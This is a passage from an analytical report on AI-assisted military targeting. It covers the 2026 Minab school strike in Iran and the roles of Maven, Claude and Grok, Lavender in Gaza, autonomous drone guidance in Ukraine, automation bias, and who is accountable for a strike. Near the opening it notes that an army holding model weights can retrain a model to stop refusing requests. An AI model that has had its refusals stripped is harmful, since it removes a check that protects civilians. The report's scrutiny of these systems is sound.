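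A stricter licence makes little difference. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but by 2024 researchers with ties to the Chinese army had adapted an early version for military intelligence work. Meta had no practical way to stop them. Later that year it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. An army that has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests, which removes the one restriction that doesn't depend on the user keeping a promise.

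Suppliers still matter when an army can use open models. To run one, the army needs its own chips and engineers, and the best closed model may do a difficult job better. If so, a company's refusal matters for as long as that advantage lasts. This gives suppliers some influence over intelligence analysis and the planning of large operations, where small improvements in a language model could be valuable. They have much less influence over a drone that picks out tanks, because an army can train such small software itself.

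## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

When the wars in Gaza and Iran began, international humanitarian law already required attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. No treaty dealt specifically with AI, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover most of the software that proposes targets for people to approve. Israel and the United States both used such software on a large scale. In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards drones that finish an attack without a pilot.

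### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Late that morning, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. In April an Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has since named 157 people who died, including 123 children. Early reports gave totals as high as 175. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls above them, though many early reports called it a girls' school. More boys than girls died.

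The school was sending its pupils home because the war had started. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first message and the strike. A teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first.

The school building stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

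There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Weapons specialists identified a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Israel does not have. Within two weeks, a US military investigation had preliminarily reached the same conclusion, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile aimed at the base.

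"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also could not enter Iran. Its chair told the council that the report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite images, video, expert advice and 75 documents from the Iranian government, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). She mentioned no Pentagon files. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report, and the US government has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

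### More than a thousand targets in a day

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage. The current Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, then proposes targets for approval. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the system identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons.

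With Maven's help, the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted.

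In an earlier American experiment, an army corps used Maven to do targeting work with about 20 people that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a 2024 account by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. The corps wanted to be able to accept or reject 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

None of these figures shows how long anyone spent on the school. American officials had been preparing Iranian targets for years, and they reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. An officer can approve a target in a minute and still be relying on weeks of careful work, but the danger is that the officer wrongly assumes somebody did that work.

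Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir's software can already pass a target directly from a sensor to a weapon once a person has approved it. The person approving the target would then have the last chance to notice a mistake.

### What officials have told reporters

The Pentagon has not explained why the school was on its target list. Reporters have pieced together several accounts from mostly anonymous officials.

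Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March, citing sources, that people had relied on outdated information. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared these images with older ones. According to heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a US database still listed the building as military, and Maven reportedly adopted that label without verification.

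An intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note was in a tool that was not linked to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials had repeatedly ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

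Bloomberg's investigation in September added over-reliance on AI and staffing cuts to the list of causes. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the findings, since the officials named AI as one of four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his opinion that a person made the final decision.

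These accounts disagree mainly about how much to blame the software, and they could all be true. People let a record go out of date, Maven quickly moved it up a list, and the people at the end of the process trusted the list. The sources may have their own reasons for blaming a machine, a dismissed colleague or an earlier administration.

The account of the ignored alerts matters most, because haste is a poor excuse for this strike. The school was a fixed building, and the United States helped choose the day the war began. If a fresh check of each site took four hours, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in ten working days.

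### Palantir's denial and Claude's part

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The company may be right in a narrow sense, since former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, and a program that repeats a wrong label from a database hasn't malfunctioned. But Palantir and its customer decided what the program would do with a label several years old. They could have designed it not to recommend the site until somebody had looked at a recent photograph.

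Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time, although the Pentagon had just begun to exclude the company from its supply chain. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Times account seems more reliable because it is based on officials close to the investigation, and later retellings could easily have turned "points of interest" into "targets".

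No published evidence connects Claude to the choice of the school. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. His claim not to know is plausible because Anthropic could not read the military's prompts. The war also involved another language model, xAI's Grok. The government said in a lawsuit that it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

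### An inquiry that nobody has published

A US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In March the Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and CENTCOM has held it since, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. CNN also found that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

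In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven picked the school. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

The Pentagon has published findings faster before. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within seven months the military released a long, partly censored report explaining the mistakes that led to the attack, and announced that it had disciplined 16 people. It brought no criminal charges, and the charity still wanted an independent inquiry, but outsiders could at least read how the crew had confused the hospital with another building.

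### Twenty seconds per person in Gaza

The most disputed system in Gaza, Lavender, produced lists of people. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 for two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, after speaking to six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had scored Gaza's residents on their likely links to armed groups and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

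According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers use the list without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could go through 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and checking that a target was a man would have caught few of these errors.

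The sources also said that during those weeks the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant, and often bombed such people at home. Families would have died under this policy even if the software had identified every militant correctly.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two sides disagree more about how officers used the software than about what it does, because officers in a hurry may treat a database's output as a final decision. The army's approval logs would show how long officers spent reviewing each target, but no outside investigator has published them. The 90 per cent figure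 is also hard to check, because it comes from former insiders and nobody else knows how the army defined a correct answer.

### Jamming and the last stretch of a drone's flight

In Ukraine, the pressure to make drones autonomous comes from enemy radio jamming. Most small attack drones have a pilot who steers by video, and the connection tends to fail just before impact. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a drone is ten kilometres from its pilot's transmitter and 100 metres from an equally powerful jammer on the target, the jammer's signal will be (10,000 / 100)², or 10,000, times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. A drone diving behind trees or a ridge may lose the connection even without jamming.

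The common solution is terminal guidance. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then follows that shape from one video frame to the next. If the link breaks, the computer steers the drone for the last few hundred metres or more.

Kateryna Bondar reported for CSIS in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, a unit needs 15 drones at a 15 per cent success rate but only two at 75 per cent. An army short of pilots and drones therefore has a strong reason to use autonomous navigation.

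Even so, these drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought about 10,000 with AI guidance out of nearly two million drones, or about 0.5 per cent. In July 2025 the manufacturer Auterion announced that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of that year under a Pentagon contract. Russia has put target-tracking software on its Lancet munitions. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a newer Russian drone, the V2U, that could reportedly search for and choose targets by itself. Neither army publishes how many of its attacks are completed by software. The figures above are more than a year old and drone designs change within months, so they probably understate present use. Both armies also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

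Under the American directive, a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, but it becomes an autonomous weapon if its software is allowed to choose another vehicle after losing the first. Soldiers who have lost a drone because the video briefly cut out would have good reason to want software that can do this.

A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But in terminal guidance a pilot has usually just seen the target on video, while the people who approved the strike on the school may have seen only a record of what the building used to be.

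### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Each of these systems is supposed to be safe because a person checks its output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, makes that check weaker than it looks.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment that most closely resembles targeting, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. Across two studies, 558 people saw a rapid series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies and civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

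The participants were not soldiers, and nobody died if they were wrong. But bad advice can mislead professionals too. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy dropped from 80 per cent to 20.

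Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore leave officers more trusting than no course. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is harder to teach than how to operate the program.

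None of these studies tested trained targeting officers using Maven or Lavender, so the percentages don't transfer directly. They do show why an investigator learns very little from knowing that a human approved every target. If software wrongly marks ten sites in every hundred, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors leave two wrong sites on the list, while reviewers who catch 20 per cent leave eight.

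### Fewer errors per strike, but more strikes

Defenders of military AI say it can protect civilians by making strikes more accurate. The Minab strike is good evidence that it could. A program that compared satellite images over time might have detected the wall and the new entrance, and one that searched public websites might have found the school. Either check would have taken seconds and could have been run on every site on the list.

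Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for protecting civilians because armed forces rarely ask for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing methods can speed up this kind of error.

Even if AI lowers the error rate, it can increase the number of wrongful strikes by making more strikes possible. Suppose an air force without AI could hit 3,000 targets in a month, of which 2 per cent, or 60, were mistakes. If AI halved the error rate but allowed the 13,000 strikes of the Iran campaign's first month, there would be 130 wrongful strikes. The error rate would have to fall below 0.5 per cent to keep the total at 60.

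This calculation assumes that AI is the reason for the extra strikes. If commanders would have attacked all 13,000 sites anyway, over a longer period, the lower error rate saves lives. A faster campaign might also end a war sooner, but the war on Iran, which was still going on in November, offers little support for that. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. When commanders begin to run out of good targets, as Cooper reportedly did by July, being able to strike quickly may also tempt them to accept weaker ones.

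There is little direct evidence on whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced there, with no sign that the software had made strikes safer. The Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, shortly before the Pentagon first used Maven in the field, so the software's effect is hard to separate from the policy's. Anyone who says AI has already reduced civilian deaths would still need evidence of their own. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results after a strike, in which case an army can't know whether its tools are helping.

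### Who answers for a strike

An inquiry into a strike can lead to discipline, criminal charges, a claim against the state or payments to victims. Each outcome requires proof of something different, and the army that carried out the strike holds most of the evidence.

| Step | What somebody must show | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal investigation | Why the site was a target and who approved it | The target file as it stood that day, alerts, approvals, software versions | The attacking army, and partly its suppliers |
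| Command responsibility | That a commander knew or should have known of crimes and failed to act | Warnings sent up the chain, earlier incident reports | The attacking army |
| Criminal court | What one person knew and intended | What was on that person's screen, and for how long | The attacking army |
| State responsibility | That the state's forces carried out an unlawful attack | Missile fragments, images, video; the target file if available | Outsiders hold part of it |
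| Compensation | Who suffered harm, and from which strike | Names, medical and forensic records | Families, local officials, groups such as Airwars |

An internal investigation has to come first because only the army can reconstruct what its software did. The investigators need a copy of the target database from the day of the strike, since a corrected database would hide the mistake. They need the version of every model involved and, for a language model, the exact prompt and answer, because the model may answer the same prompt differently a second time. They also need the log of alerts, including who dismissed them. The laws of war do not expressly require an army to keep such logs, and a sealed record would help only if the army had made it before the dispute.

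The American military also judges its own conduct. After The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities in Iran, Cooper said that 38 of the 39 cases were unconnected to American munitions. Airwars records that he based this on the military's own "comprehensive assessment". He may be right, but others can't verify his claim without seeing the assessment.

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by people under their effective control if the superiors knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. A general who ordered 1,000 strikes a day is therefore not responsible under this doctrine for a subordinate's honest mistake. The general might be responsible if the logs showed that officers knowingly approved unverified sites and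 that reports of this had reached headquarters.

A criminal court must look at one person's state of mind. The UN mission concluded that the United States had struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). That describes recklessness, which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. CNN's report of ignored alerts could be crucial because an officer who saw a warning and dismissed it is in a different legal position from one who never saw it, and the alert log would record which happened.

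The court would also need jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the court's authority over crimes on its territory, but this would expose its own officials to prosecution, and the same UN mission accused them of crimes against humanity. Palestine is a member, so the court can examine strikes in Gaza, although it would need Israeli records to prove how officers used Lavender. That leaves American military courts to try any crimes at Minab, and their prosecutors work for the department that has kept the inquiry secret.

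A state, by contrast, is responsible for whatever its armed forces do, so nobody has to identify the guilty officer or prove intent. Iran took this route after the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people. It sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Iran would struggle to bring a similar case today, because two of the three treaties it relied on protect civil aviation and would not cover a school, and the United States has since withdrawn from the third, a 1955 treaty of friendship.

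Compensation needs the least cooperation from the attacker, because the families and Airwars have already established who died. The UN mission urged both governments to pay full compensation to victims of their violations (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Payment can also substitute for an explanation. After Kunduz, the United States gave about $6,000 to the family of each person killed, as an expression of sympathy that carried no legal responsibility.

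### The claimed accountability gap

Some philosophers and campaigners argue that AI creates an accountability gap. When software picks the target, the programmer didn't choose the victim, the operator didn't understand the machine and the commander didn't expect the mistake, so nobody has the guilty mind that criminal law requires. The argument is strongest for a weapon that selects its own target hours after launch.

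It fits the school in Minab less well. By most accounts a person approved the strike, and Human Rights Watch argued that it "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions. The problem is that many people each played a small part. One failed to update a record, another filed a note in the wrong tool, others may have dismissed alerts, and somebody approved a list. Large organisations had this problem long before AI. The Vincennes had no AI on board, and investigators blamed its overwhelmed crew.

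AI makes it even harder to assign responsibility for a strike, because it gives everyone involved one more thing to blame. In March, when asked whether AI had a role, Hegseth's office referred the question to CENTCOM, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An army could prevent much of this by naming one officer before each strike to answer for the age and quality of the intelligence. The law already permits this, and it requires no new technology.

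### What a code review would have caught

If a world authority had reviewed only the models in these systems before the wars, it would have missed most of the reported causes, because they lay in data, staffing and orders. A broader review that also tested how each whole system behaved could have found more of them.

| Reported or possible failure | Would a code review have caught it? |
|---|---|
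| The database listed a school as a military site | No; the error was in the data |
| Maven accepted an old label without verification | Yes, if reviewers tested it with outdated records |
| The analyst's note sat in an unconnected tool | Only if the review covered the links between systems |
| Officers ignored alerts | No, though reviewers could have required the software to block old targets |
| Too few staff checked for civilian harm | No |
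| Lavender wrongly marked one person in ten | Yes, with reliable test data |
| Officers spent 20 seconds on each name | No |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | No; this was an order |
| A drone loses its target and follows the wrong vehicle | Often, through testing |

The Lavender case shows another limit of code review. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army had already measured the system's error rate and decided to go ahead, so a reviewer would have told the army nothing new. The authority would have needed the power to rule that one error in ten was too many.

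Maven's handling of old labels is the strongest argument for a review, because a simple test would have been enough to check it. A tester could give the system a site with a ten-year-old record and see whether it requests a new photograph. The Pentagon could run this test now without disclosing any code.
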